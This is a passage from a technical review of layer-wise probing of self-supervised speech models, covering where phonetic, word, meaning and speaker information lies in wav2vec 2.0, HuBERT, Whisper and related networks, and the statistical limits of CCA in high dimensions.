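| Whisper | an intermediate layer, then a slight drop | rises to the last encoder layer | deepest encoder layers |

In 2021, Pasad and colleagues located phone content in wav2vec 2.0 Base using mutual information rather than CCA with phone labels. They sorted the pooled vectors into 500 clusters and calculated how much knowing a vector's cluster reduces uncertainty about its phone. The CCA score with pronunciation embeddings followed a broadly similar curve. Later work puts the peak somewhat differently. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* describes the phonetic curve from Pasad's group as rising towards layer 5, peaking around layer 9 and falling sharply after layer 10. Phones are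 therefore probably easiest to recover in the middle of this network, but the exact layer is much less certain.

In the Large model trained on 60,000 hours, phonetic content peaks twice, with a dip between the peaks at roughly layers 13 to 17. Word identity is high in those layers. Pasad and colleagues interpret them as the most contextual layers, which represent more than individual sounds, before more local detail returns near the top. A Large model trained on only 960 hours has no such dip, which suggests that the amount of training data causes it, since the two networks are the same size.

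HuBERT and WavLM keep phonetic content up to their final layers. This makes sense if the clusters they learn to predict behave roughly like phones, and HuBERT's designers saw the same trend when they clustered features from its layers. They also reported that phonetic content peaks at a lower layer in the first-round HuBERT, whose target clusters come from mel-type features. Pasad and colleagues inferred from this that the layer the target comes from may matter more than the form of the loss. *Iterative refinement, not training objective* later examined the same question.

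data2vec fits the idea about targets too. Its targets come from the teacher's top eight layers, which in the 12-layer Base version are layers 5 to 12. Pasad found that the first peak coincides with the shallowest of the target layers and that the second lies near the deepest. The second peak deserves some caution, because mutual information shows only the early peak for phones in data2vec Base, followed by a steady decline.

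Phonetic and word content diverge most clearly in Whisper, where phonetic content declines slightly towards the end of the encoder while word content keeps rising. The decoder outputs pieces of words, so word content is more useful to it than phonetic content. The two also diverge in VG-HuBERT, which continues HuBERT's training on pairs of images and spoken captions. After this training, its final layers lose much of their phonetic content but keep more word content than HuBERT's do. AV-HuBERT, which learns from videos of moving lips, keeps its phonetic content. Pasad guesses that lip movements act as phonetic supervision.

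### The middle of the word

Averaging all the frames of a word hides where in the word the information lies. To locate it, Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, ran the word-identity analysis on the average of each quarter of the word and on single frames from five evenly spaced positions. Pasad reports the experiment in detail. In every model they examined, the second and third quarters each scored as high as the average of the whole word. In a 300-millisecond word, that means about four frames near the middle identify the word as well as all 15 do.

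In the deeper layers, the frame in the middle of "seven" evidently carries more than the sound of a "v". But the score measures what the best linear map can extract after being fitted to labelled examples. When the researchers compared the raw vectors without fitting anything, WavLM Base did better with all the frames than with any quarter of them, so the content of the middle frames is more accessible in some models than in others.

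Frames near a word's edges may score lower because they contain sound from the neighbouring word and because any error in the aligner's boundaries affects them first.

### Pronunciation first, then syntax and meaning

The three remaining word views help separate what a word sounds like from what it means. In all the models Pasad analysed, correlation with the pronunciation embeddings was stronger at lower layers than correlation with the part-of-speech or word-sense attributes. The layer that best encodes these word properties again depends on the training target, and is lower in networks that recover local features than in the other networks.

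Syntax and meaning are harder to separate by layer. In the Base models, the same middle layers correlate best with both. Studies of BERT had found different linguistic properties at different depths, but a text model receives pieces of words as input and can use all its layers for structure. A speech model first has to work out the sounds, which takes many of its layers. The Large speech models show some separation. The word-sense curve has a more pronounced peak than the part-of-speech curve, which has a broader plateau than the pronunciation curve.

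Because the Penn Treebank consists of news and the models learned mostly from audiobooks, Pasad repeated the syntax analysis with attributes from LinES, a tagged corpus of literature, and got similar curves. In a two-dimensional plot of about 7,000 word vectors, words with the same part of speech lay closer together in WavLM than in wav2vec 2.0, which is consistent with wav2vec 2.0's lower correlation.

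For the Large wav2vec 2.0 model, the evidence about meaning is inconsistent. In 2021, Pasad and colleagues compared its layers with GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from which words occur together in text, and found the highest similarity at layers 14–16. A later comparison with word-sense attributes peaked at layer 11. The difference is too large to ignore, particularly since layer 11 was one of the two phonetic peaks in the earlier study. The two analyses differ in what they compared the layers with, in sample size (4,800 segments for GloVe, 167,000 for word senses) and in how they treated held-out data, so we cannot tell from the published curves which of these moved the peak.

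Word-similarity tests give the earlier result some independent support. Pasad and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over all its occurrences and tested them on eleven benchmarks in which people had rated how similar two words are in meaning. Layer 15 performed best, beating both a comparison of the words' spellings and the pronunciation embeddings, so its vectors encode some meaning beyond sound. Layer 15 did worse than GloVe and than Speech2Vec, a model designed to learn word meaning from speech.

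Pasad tested whole sentences using 638 spoken pairs that people had rated for similarity in meaning. He averaged the frames of each sentence into one vector, then correlated the cosine similarities of the pairs with the ratings. Counting the words two transcripts share gives a correlation of 0.40. The best speech representation, from layer 11 of VG-HuBERT, reached 0.64, and a text model had reached 0.77 in earlier work.

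Whisper did not outperform the models trained on speech alone, despite its training on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. Its decoder, which this analysis does not cover, may do more of the semantic processing. Averaging across frames may also discard some of the information in the encoder's output, since the decoder can attend to individual frames and does not depend on their average.

Of all the models, AV-HuBERT has the weakest correlation with syntax and meaning, though its last layers are among the best for phones and pronunciation. Pasad suggests that lip movements make the masked speech too easy to fill in, so the model can do it without learning as much about what a speaker is likely to say.

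### The last two layers, and what fine-tuning changes

Most CCA curves for wav2vec 2.0 have a kink at the end, where at least one of the last two layers departs from the trend of the earlier layers. Pasad and colleagues traced this to masking. The model is trained on recordings with about half of the frames hidden, while an analyst normally gives it the complete recording. When they switched masking back on and looked only at the hidden segments, the kink disappeared. Phonetic and word content, as measured by mutual information, also rose in the last two layers and fell in all the others.

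They left open exactly how this connects to the training objective. A plausible explanation is that the loss applies only at masked frames, so nothing directly constrains the top layers' output at unmasked frames. In any case, a low score for the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 partly reflects a mismatch between training and measurement.

The kink is also absent after fine-tuning for speech recognition, which adds a linear output layer and trains the network further on transcribed speech. Pasad and colleagues compared each layer before and after fine-tuning on 10 minutes, 100 hours and 960 hours of this speech. The upper layers changed most. After fine-tuning, they became less similar to the input with depth instead of more similar, much like the upper layers of Whisper.

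After fine-tuning, scores for word identity improved throughout layers 19–24 of the Large model. Scores for phone identity did not improve consistently, and the measures of meaning changed much less. This is roughly what one would expect from training that rewards correct spelling. Because layer-wise curves depend on the model's weights, the curves for pretrained wav2vec 2.0 are not a reliable guide to a fine-tuned version, especially in the upper layers.

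### Two peaks from an extra loss

Published models are hard to compare because they differ in several ways at once. Clark, Cevoli and colleagues (2024) had better material for comparison in *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions*, which applies Pasad's method to MR-HuBERT, a version of HuBERT whose middle block works at a lower time resolution. In the basic model, the first four layers produce a vector every 20 milliseconds, the next four every 40, and the last four every 20 again. Its designers hoped that the slower layers would capture larger units, such as words. An auxiliary loss at the lower resolution makes the network predict cluster numbers halfway through as well as at the end.

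MR-HuBERT's word-identity curve peaks near the end, as in ordinary HuBERT, and again near the middle, in the layers with lower time resolution. The middle peak seems to depend on the auxiliary loss rather than the lower resolution, so it is not good evidence for the designers' idea. It disappeared entirely in a variant without the loss but remained in one without the lower resolution. Adding a third resolution of 80 milliseconds did not change the word curve, and Clark and colleagues also found no gain in phone or meaning content from lowering the resolution.

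Speech recognition showed the same pattern. The error rate was 5.85% for the full model and 5.82% without the lower resolution, but 6.35% without the auxiliary loss. The lower resolution does save computation. But a layer in this model becomes rich in word content because a nearby loss favors predictable units, and its time scale has little effect, at least up to 80 milliseconds. Many words last several times longer than that, so the experiment does not show what a much coarser resolution would do.

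### Newer networks

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether the same order appears in other kinds of networks. Lin, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models*, replaced HuBERT's transformer layers with Mamba layers and kept the rest of the training recipe nearly the same. Mamba layers pass a running summary along the recording instead of letting every frame attend to every other, so long recordings take much less computation. The CCA scores with phone labels started lower and climbed more steeply with depth than in the transformer versions, but they also peaked at the final or near-final layers, so HuBERT's late phonetic peak evidently does not require self-attention.

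*Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) repeated Pasad's procedure for phones and words and extended it to speaker identity. For speakers, each utterance is one example, and CCA compares the average over all its frames with a one-hot speaker label. The study attributes the difference between the two models to HuBERT's repeated rounds of training on its own clusters.

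Gemma-4-12B departs furthest from the older designs because it has no speech encoder. It cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces, passes each through a single linear map, and feeds the results directly into a 48-layer text-generating transformer. Any conversion of sound into phones therefore has to happen inside the language model. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) looked for this conversion using linear probes on TIMIT, a corpus with detailed phone annotations. They used different speakers for training and testing for most properties. As a control, they trained a second set of probes on shuffled labels.

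| Property | Layer with the best score | Score there | Score at layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch (share of variance explained) | 4 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Energy (share of variance explained) | 5 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Voicing (F1) | 7 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Phone identity, 57 phones (F1) | 11 | 0.65 | 0.08 |

F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its answers that are right, here averaged over the classes. At layer 0, before the network adds any context, phone identity scores 0.04, compared with about 0.016 for the shuffled control. The beginnings of words are also easiest to detect at layer 11. By layer 24 the phone score has fallen to 0.13. The order found in the speech encoders therefore reappears in a quite different type of network, compressed into the first quarter of its layers.

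Rahul and colleagues interpret their result as showing what a linear probe can recover and make no claim about what the model uses. The steep fall after layer 11 is ambiguous in the same way as the falls in wav2vec 2.0, since later tokens can absorb information from earlier ones. Several properties also have broad peaks, so layer 11 is the best layer but only slightly better than its neighbours.

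*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) used linear probes on two versions of WavLM and on Whisper Large, and found that acoustic features were easiest to recover in early layers and semantic features in late layers. The late layers were also close to those with the highest intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions, including curved ones, needed to describe a layer's vectors. Work on speech codecs, which compress speech into discrete tokens, has found less semantic content. *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (2026) compared the distances between the codes of word pairs in four codecs and found that all four preserved substantially more phonetic than semantic information.

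### Other languages, speakers and dialects

Nearly all of the results so far concern English models and English speech. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) tested wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese, each on all four languages and on Thai. Earlier work on English had found that the directions that distinguish speakers are almost at right angles to those that distinguish phones. This was also true of the models for the other languages, even on speech in a language they had not been trained on. Where this holds, a linear map can pick out the phones and ignore the speaker, which is when CCA works best.

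Several studies place speaker information in lower layers than linguistic content. *Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Representations for Age and Gender Classification* used recordings of children, whose pitch and articulation vary more than those of adults. In four variants of wav2vec 2.0, layers 1–7 were better than deeper layers for recognising age and gender. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2025) broke speaker identity down into gender, pitch, tempo, energy and emotion, and found a consistent three-stage hierarchy across several model families.

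In Gemma-4-12B, too, the speaker's identity, gender and dialect region are most accessible in the early to middle layers. After that, identity becomes much harder to recover, while gender remains more accessible. The identity probe only had to distinguish between speakers from its training data, which is easier than recognising a new voice.

Dialect is a harder test of what "phonetic content" means, because speakers may leave out a sound that the dictionary lists. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* used 6,760 words from interviews with African American speakers in Washington, DC and Detroit, about half of them with the final consonant dropped. The probes were neural networks with one hidden layer of 200 units, so their scores reflect some nonlinear structure that CCA would miss.

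The first task was to tell reduced from full pronunciations. Accuracy was typically between 70% and 80%. In wav2vec 2.0 Base it peaked at layer 5 and rose again around layer 9, while in Whisper Small it rose and then levelled off. In the second task, the researchers trained a probe on the "n" from words that had lost their final "t" or "d", and tested whether it could tell full "nt" from full "nd" clusters. Accuracy peaked around layer 9 in both models, at about 93–96%. The vector for the "n" indicates which consonant is missing even when the speaker does not pronounce it.

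The paper interprets this as evidence that the models represent reduction as a systematic variant of the full form, similar to how a listener restores a missing sound. A simpler possibility is that the probe could identify a word such as "want" or "hand" from context and predict the consonant from the word, without the network representing the missing sound itself. By layer 9 a frame carries a good deal of information about its word, and the training and test sets shared no speakers but apparently did share words.

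## What explains the layer-wise curves, and what they predict

wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT have nearly the same network, yet phone and word scores fall sharply in the top layers of wav2vec 2.0 and mostly hold up in those of HuBERT. Something in the training must cause this, and a designer who knew what it was could build models that keep linguistic content to the end. People who only use the models have a more practical concern, which is whether the layer with the highest score is also the best one to build on.

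### Three differences between two similar models

The layer-wise curves were first explained by the training objective. Chung, Belinkov and Glass (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, compared nine small speech models that differed in objective, network type and direction of processing. Under both SVCCA and CKA, models with the same objective were always more alike than models with different objectives, even when the models with different objectives shared an architecture. But the study did not compare individual layers, and its definition of "objective" covers both what the network predicts and how the loss scores the prediction. Pasad and colleagues compared eleven models in 2022 and also linked the curves to the objective, though they suspected that the source of the target mattered more than the form of the loss.

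wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT differ in three relevant ways:

- **Loss.** Both networks have to produce an output that is closer to the right target than to the alternatives, and the two formulas are almost identical. In wav2vec 2.0 the alternatives are 100 distractors from the same utterance. In HuBERT they are all the other clusters.
- **Stability of the targets.** wav2vec 2.0 learns its codebooks while it trains, so its targets keep changing. HuBERT's cluster labels stay fixed throughout a training run.
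- **Rounds of training.** HuBERT goes through at least two, each with labels from the previous one's network, and wav2vec 2.0 goes through only one.

Hsu and colleagues had already found some evidence that the training round matters. In first-round HuBERT, the last few layers represented phones much less well than the middle layers, whereas the second-round network generally improved with depth. They suggested that the top layers of the first network learn to mimic bad labels. Those labels come from mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). Knowing a frame's first-round label removes only about 25% of the uncertainty about its phone, compared with close to 70% for a second-round label.

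Vielzeuf (2024), in *Investigating the 'Autoencoder Behavior' in Speech Self-Supervised Models*, tracked CCA word scores during training and found the same pattern. First-round HuBERT developed a decline in its top layers like that of wav2vec 2.0, but second-round HuBERT did not. Both rounds use the same loss, so the loss can't explain this difference. It could still explain part of the difference between HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, and testing that required changing only the loss.

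### HuBERT with the loss from wav2vec 2.0

Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, tested the effect of the training objective by putting wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss into the code for HuBERT Base. They trained a standard and a contrastive version on the same recordings and the same kind of first-round labels as the original HuBERT Base. For the second round, they trained a new network of each kind, both on labels made by clustering the sixth-layer output of the standard first-round network. They then ran Pasad's CCA procedure on every layer.

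| Model | Loss | Source of the targets | Training updates | Peak word score | Word score in the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, round 1 | classification | MFCC clusters | 250,000 | about 0.6, layers 6–7 | falls to near its starting level |
| Contrastive HuBERT, round 1 | contrastive | MFCC clusters | 250,000 | about 0.6, layers 6–7 | falls to near its starting level |
| HuBERT, round 2 | classification | layer 6 of HuBERT, round 1 | 250,000 | about 0.66, layer 9 | falls much less |
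| Contrastive HuBERT, round 2 | contrastive | layer 6 of HuBERT, round 1 | 250,000 | about 0.66, layer 9 | falls much less |
| HuBERT, round 3 | classification | layer 9 of HuBERT, round 2 | 250,000 | higher than in round 2 | higher than in round 2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | contrastive | layer 0, learned during training | 500,000 | similar to round 1 | similar to round 1 |

The loss made no comparable difference in either round. Phone scores followed the same pattern as word scores, falling steeply after layer 9 in both first-round models but not in the second-round ones. A third round changed the phone scores little. Speaker scores, by contrast, were highest in the final layers in the first round, dropped there in the second, and dropped further in the third.

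The advantage of a second-round HuBERT does not seem to come simply from more training. The model depends on 500,000 updates in total, 250,000 for its own weights and 250,000 for the network that supplied its labels. In the long wav2vec 2.0 run, the model also had 500,000 updates but still behaved like a first-round model.

In iterative refinement, each round starts from new random weights and inherits only a set of labels. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the labels shape the top layers, as Pasad and colleagues had suspected. The number of clusters also rises from 100 to 500 between the first two rounds, but this is probably a minor factor. In measurements by Hsu and colleagues, the labels removed 25% of the uncertainty about phones with 100 MFCC clusters and 29% with 500, but more than 57% with 100 clusters of layer-6 features.

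It is less clear why wav2vec 2.0 does not improve its own targets in the same way. Huo and Dunbar suggest that good representations may be harder to learn while the targets are moving, and that HuBERT may benefit from starting afresh in each round. However, the targets of wav2vec 2.0 are also purely local, and the experiment did not separate the effect of moving targets from that of local ones. The targets of data2vec also change at every step, but they come from upper layers, and its CCA curves for phones and words have a second peak deep in the network. Moving targets alone therefore do not seem to be enough to cause the loss of phone and word content in the top layers, although data2vec differs from wav2vec 2.0 in other ways as well.

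Huo and Dunbar also conjecture that HuBERT loses speaker information because of its initial training targets and its data. The lower-order MFCCs it starts from already leave out much of what distinguishes voices. Each LibriSpeech recording also has only one speaker, so no single input contains two voices to compare. The first network would then emphasize speech sounds over voices, and clustering its output would strengthen this emphasis and pass it on to the next network.

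Huo and Dunbar trained one Base-sized network per condition, each with convolutional and transformer layers and a masked prediction task, and measured only phones, words and speakers. Each CCA score is an average over nine fits, which show how stable the scores are across samples of speech, but not how much the curves would vary between training runs. The second-round contrastive network also learned from the standard HuBERT's labels instead of labels from its own first round. Its own labels would probably have worked about as well, since the two first-round networks had similar curves.

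### Depth, rounds and published comparisons

A comparison of task performance suggests something similar. In *Efficient Training of Self-Supervised Speech Foundation Models on a Compute Budget*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and a model that reconstructs speech features, using the same building blocks and amount of compute. With 12 narrow layers, the phone error rate was 21.9% for HuBERT and 27.7% for wav2vec 2.0. With three wide layers and about as many parameters, the rates were 36.3% and 37.4%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the shape of the network matters more than the objective. Their HuBERT kept its repeated clustering, so even the gap of almost six points between the deeper models may come from better labels rather than the loss.

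The published Large models are hard to compare directly because they differ in the number of training rounds. Hsu and colleagues trained HuBERT Large on clusters from the ninth layer of the second-round Base model, which makes it in effect a third-round model, whereas wav2vec 2.0 Large had only one round.

If better labels are the cause, more rounds might help further. Vielzeuf divided the same total number of updates into ten rounds, each longer than the last, and took the labels from progressively higher layers. The best layer for words moved from 9 to 11. After fine-tuning on ten hours of transcribed speech, the word error rate on clean test recordings was 4.1%, compared with 4.4% for Vielzeuf's reproduction of the original recipe. A variant that also increased the number of clusters reached the original's final error rate in 847 GPU-hours instead of 1,900. When the ten rounds were of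 equal length, the error rate rose to 5.5%, probably because the early rounds with poor labels took up too much of the training.

### Does the highest score mark the best layer?

Pasad and colleagues tested how well the curves predict each layer's usefulness for practical tasks, using wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT in both sizes. They froze each model and trained a separate task system on the output of each layer, or of every other layer in the Large models. The tasks were phone recognition, speech recognition, and three forms of intent classification, which means identifying what a speaker is asking for. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the layers' ranking by task performance with their ranking by CCA score. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated.

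Across ten combinations of task and model, the mean rank correlation between CCA word scores and task performance was 0.90. Performance on the two recognition tasks correlated well with both phone and word scores. Performance on intent classification correlated much more closely with word scores than with phone scores, presumably because the intent of a request depends on its words.

The weights in a learned sum of all the layers only partly indicate which layers are useful, even though they are learned from the task itself. Their mean rank correlation with single-layer performance was 0.66.

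Learned weights are a weak baseline, however, so the 0.90 is more impressive on its own than in comparison with them. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024), a benchmark of 33 models on 15 tasks, found that learned weights are an unreliable guide to layer performance even after all the layers are put on the same numerical scale. Their rank correlation with layer performance was 0.39 for phone recognition, 0.49 for speaker identification and −0.69 for voice conversion (changing a recording so that someone else seems to be speaking). Part of the reason may be that neighbouring layers contain much the same information, so a system can put its weight on either of them.

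The benchmark also shows how much the choice of layer can matter. The phone error rate for wav2vec 2.0 Base was 28.4% with only the last layer and 5.7% with a weighted sum of all layers. For HuBERT Base, the rates were 6.9% and 5.4%. One would predict this pattern from the CCA curves.

A well-chosen single layer can do better than a weighted sum of all layers. In the tests by Pasad and colleagues, the best single layer reduced speech recognition errors by 4–9% relative to the weighted sum in wav2vec 2.0 Base and both sizes of HuBERT. On intent tasks it matched or beat the weighted sum in every case except one task with HuBERT. The best layer was never one of the top two, so a user could save computation by dropping the layers above it. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* found that single layers did better only for some models and tasks. It kept the weighted sum as the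 default, partly because the weighted sum needs one training run, whereas finding the best layer needs one run per layer.

CCA can shorten the search for the best layer, since scoring a layer takes seconds, while training a recogniser on it takes up to 200,000 steps. For intent tasks, the best layer was always among the three with the highest word scores. For phone and speech recognition, it was among the top six on both phone and word scores. The top-three rule is useful, but the top-six rule helps little with a 12-layer model, where a randomly chosen layer has a 50% chance of being in the top six on either score.

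Layers 22 and 24 of wav2vec 2.0 Large have good phone scores, about 0.6, but speech recognisers built on them failed to converge. CCA receives phones that an aligner has already cut out and averaged, and it computes the best linear map directly. A recogniser has to find the sounds in a continuous sequence and learn how to do this by gradient descent.

Numerical scale may be part of the problem. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* notes that the last layer of several Large models has very small values, which affect gradient descent but not CCA. This cannot be the whole explanation, because HuBERT Large also has very small last-layer values and Pasad reports no such failure for it.

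### What a correlation across layers can hide

A high rank correlation does not guarantee that the layer with the highest CCA score is the best one for a task. Suppose that CCA ranks the 12 layers of a Base model in the same order as task performance does, except that the four best layers are reversed. The rank correlation is still 0.93, although the layer that CCA puts first is only the fourth best for the task. Conversely, the two rankings can share most of their best layers even when the correlation is low. Pasad and colleagues found some cases like this, in which a few outlying layers lowered the correlation.

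A model's layers are also not independent evidence, because each layer computes its output from the one below. This makes the curves smooth, and two smooth curves that rise and then fall at similar depths will correlate strongly whatever they measure. In wav2vec 2.0 Base, the curves for phones, words, pronunciation and meaning all peak in the middle layers. If a recogniser works best on those layers, the correlation therefore can't show which of these it uses.

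For this reason, testing more models is more informative than testing more layers. In 2025, Pasad added the two sizes of data2vec and compared the layers of all six models together. Word scores still tracked performance well, even between layers of different models. Phone scores tracked it less well, mainly because of data2vec. Pasad suggests that phonetic content may be less concentrated in individual frames in data2vec than in models that learn from discrete targets. The main speech recognition plots leave out layers 22 and 24 of wav2vec 2.0 Large to make the trend easier to see, so the agreement in those plots looks somewhat better than it is.

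A score can only help if it measures something the task needs. *Selection of Layers from Self-supervised Learning Models for Predicting Mean-Opinion-Score of Speech* (2025) found that early layers predict listeners' ratings of sound quality better than the last layer does. Deepfake detectors may also depend on traces that a phone or word label does not capture. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a result for XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, in which layer 6 alone had an error rate of 5.6%, compared with 9.8% for a combination of all layers. Layer 6 was found by checking the error for each layer, a step that a CCA curve would ideally make unnecessary.

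Voice conversion needs a layer with much speech content but little speaker information, or the original voice leaks into the result. Finding that layer requires reading a phone curve and a speaker curve together. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, the best results came from a layer of data2vec Large with a phone error rate of 2.6% and a speaker identification accuracy of only 7.4%.

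### Resetting the top layers

A more demanding test is to change a network based on its curves and see whether it performs better. Pasad and colleagues did this in their 2021 study, after finding that the top layers of wav2vec 2.0 hold relatively little phone and word content and change the most during fine-tuning for speech recognition. They reasoned that these layers' pretrained weights might be a worse starting point than random ones, so they reset the top one to three layers of the Base model before fine-tuning, choosing the number on development data. The table gives the word error rates without and with the reset.

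| Transcribed speech for fine-tuning | Layers reset | Clean test recordings | Harder test recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 | 49.0% → 44.1% | 56.7% → 51.8% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 20.3% → 19.8% | 29.8% → 29.3% |
| 10 hours | 1 | 11.3% → 10.9% | 20.6% → 19.4% |

The results matched the prediction, although the gain was large only with ten minutes of labels. With so little data, fine-tuning probably cannot undo what the top layers learned in pretraining. Even the better recogniser got 44% of the words wrong, and it is unclear how much of the gain would remain in a complete system that includes a language model. Hsu and colleagues report a 9.1% error rate for such a system, using the same model and amount of labelled speech.

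Other researchers had already found that resetting top layers helps the text model BERT, so the idea did not come from the curves alone. Pasad and colleagues did not report a control in which they reset lower layers instead. If poor targets spoil the top layers, resetting those layers should help a second-round HuBERT less, but the 2021 experiment covered only wav2vec 2.0 Base.

A more recent result is consistent with this account. *Windowed SummaryMixing* (2026) replaced self-attention in the top layers of wav2vec 2.0 Large and XLS-R with a newly initialized mechanism that needs less computation, then fine-tuned the models on small amounts of Hindi and Spanish. Word error rates rose when the replacement went beyond the last two layers. The top two layers thus seem to be the most expendable for speech recognition, at least in models trained like wav2vec 2.0.

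### Where to put adapters

The curves were less helpful when Pasad used them to decide where to place low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves a layer's pretrained weights frozen and adds a small trainable correction, the product of two narrow matrices. In HuBERT Base, each adapted layer added about 24,600 trainable parameters, compared with about 90 million for fine-tuning the whole model. If only a few layers need an adapter, the number of trainable parameters falls further.

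Pasad tried this on two tasks with 18 classes each. One was to classify dialogue acts, such as questions or apologies, using 7 hours of training speech. The other was to identify the scenario of a spoken request, using 85 hours. The scores are from development data.

| Layers with adapters | Dialogue acts (F1) | Best placement | Request scenario (accuracy) | Best placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
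| none, model frozen | 68.0 | – | 62.7% | – |
| 1 | 71.5 | 12 | 69.1% | 12 |
| 2 | 73.6 | 11, 12 | 71.7% | 11, 12 |
| 3 | 74.6 | 1, 3, 10 | 72.5% | 10, 11, 12 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 1, 7, 11, 12 | 76.8% | 2, 8, 11, 12 |
| all 12 | 75.5 | – | 79.0% | – |
| none, whole model fine-tuned | 74.8 | – | 88.6% | – |

For dialogue acts, four well-placed adapters did as well as twelve. Pasad tested every combination of up to four layers, including 495 sets of four. The best result from so many combinations will be partly due to luck, so its lead of 0.2 over adapters in all layers means little. On the scenario task, Pasad tried only placements that had worked well for dialogue acts, so the similar pattern there is only partly independent evidence.

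With four adapters, the best placements on both tasks included a layer near the bottom as well as the top two. Pasad guesses that the lower layers need to adjust to recordings that sound different from audiobooks, while the upper layers adjust to the new task. The CCA comparison would instead suggest adapting only the last three layers, because with adapters in every layer, the similarity between the original and the adapted network stayed above 0.9 up to layer 9 and then fell steeply.

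A small change in CCA similarity can still be important. If 20 of a layer's 768 canonical correlations fell from 1 to 0, their unweighted mean would still be 0.97, even if later layers needed those 20 directions for the task. The curve for the fully fine-tuned model matches the best adapter placements more closely, because it drops fastest over layers 0–2 and 9–12. But drawing that curve requires fine-tuning the whole model first, which adapters are meant to avoid.

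## What goes wrong when features have many dimensions

A layer's vector has 768 or 1,024 numbers, so CCA can choose from a vast range of weighted sums. In a limited set of examples, some of these sums will correlate with almost any property by chance. The main danger of high dimension is therefore that CCA will overstate how closely the layer and the property are related. Nonlinear structure isn't the cause, since this happens even when every real relationship is linear or when there is no relationship at all.

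### When dimensions outnumber examples

Kornblith and colleagues proved that, in the extreme case, CCA cannot distinguish two layers. Suppose layers $X$ and $Y$ each have $p \ge n$ features for the same $n$ examples, and both matrices have rank $n$, so no example's vector is a weighted sum of the others. If a similarity measure $s$ keeps its value when an invertible matrix multiplies its first argument, as CCA does, then $s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)$ for any third set of vectors $Z$, such as phone labels.

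If $p = n$, the proof takes one line. $X$ is then square and invertible, so $A = X^{-1}Y$ is invertible too, and

$$s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)$$

If $p > n$, $X$ is not square and has no inverse. Kornblith and colleagues extend it with $p - n$ rows that form a basis of its null space (the vectors at right angles to every row of $X$). This gives an invertible square matrix $X'$, and extending $Y$ the same way gives $Y'$. If $A = X'^{-1}Y'$, then $X'A = Y'$. The top $n$ rows of this equation are $XA = Y$, and the rest of the argument follows as before.

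The score for phones would be the same even if $X$ came from a trained network and $Y$ from one with random weights. For CCA, that score is also the maximum. After centring, $n - 1$ independent features can reproduce any list of $n$ centred values exactly, so some combination of them correlates perfectly with any label that varies. An analyst with 600 annotated words from a little-studied language and a model with 1,024 numbers per vector would therefore get correlations of 1 in every layer if the same words were used for fitting and scoring.

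Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a useful measure should not be invariant to all invertible linear maps, and propose CKA instead. Scoring on new words would also expose the overfitting, but the answer would still not be unique, because infinitely many sets of weights fit the 600 words perfectly and give different predictions for new ones. Software typically picks the smallest weights, and that choice depends on the scale of the features, which is not supposed to affect CCA.

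### Chance correlations among 7,000 samples

Speech studies usually have several times more samples than dimensions, so the theorem does not apply to them, but overfitting still affects them. Suppose there are 7,000 samples, each with 768 random features and a single target number unrelated to them. After centring, the target's values form a vector in a 6,999-dimensional space, and the weighted sums of the features fill a 768-dimensional subspace. Because the subspace is randomly oriented relative to the target, it captures on average 768/6,999 of the target's squared length, or 11%. The fitted correlation is the square root of this, about 0.33, although the true correlation is zero. With 1,024 features, the fitted correlation rises to about 0.38.

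If the target is a coin flip for each sample, the same fit classifies about 64% of the 7,000 samples correctly. It will not get them all right, as a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 makes clear. For $n$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions (no $d$ of them lie in one plane through the origin), the number of ways to label the points with two classes that such a plane can separate is

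$$C(n, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

When $n = 2d$, the sum covers exactly half of the binomial coefficients, so a plane can separate half of the $2^n$ labellings. For example, four points in two dimensions have 16 labellings, and a line through the origin can separate 8 of them. In 768 dimensions, the halfway mark is 1,536 points. Below 768 points every labelling is separable, and at 7,000 points practically none are. Perfect accuracy on 7,000 training samples would therefore be strong evidence of real structure, but a correlation of 0.33 would be no evidence of it.

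When both views have many dimensions, CCA can choose weights on both sides, and chance correlations grow further. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, review the mathematics for large datasets. For two unrelated Gaussian views with $p$ and $q$ dimensions and $n$ samples, where $p + q < n$, the squared canonical correlations follow a distribution named after Kenneth Wachter. The largest correlation settles near its upper edge:

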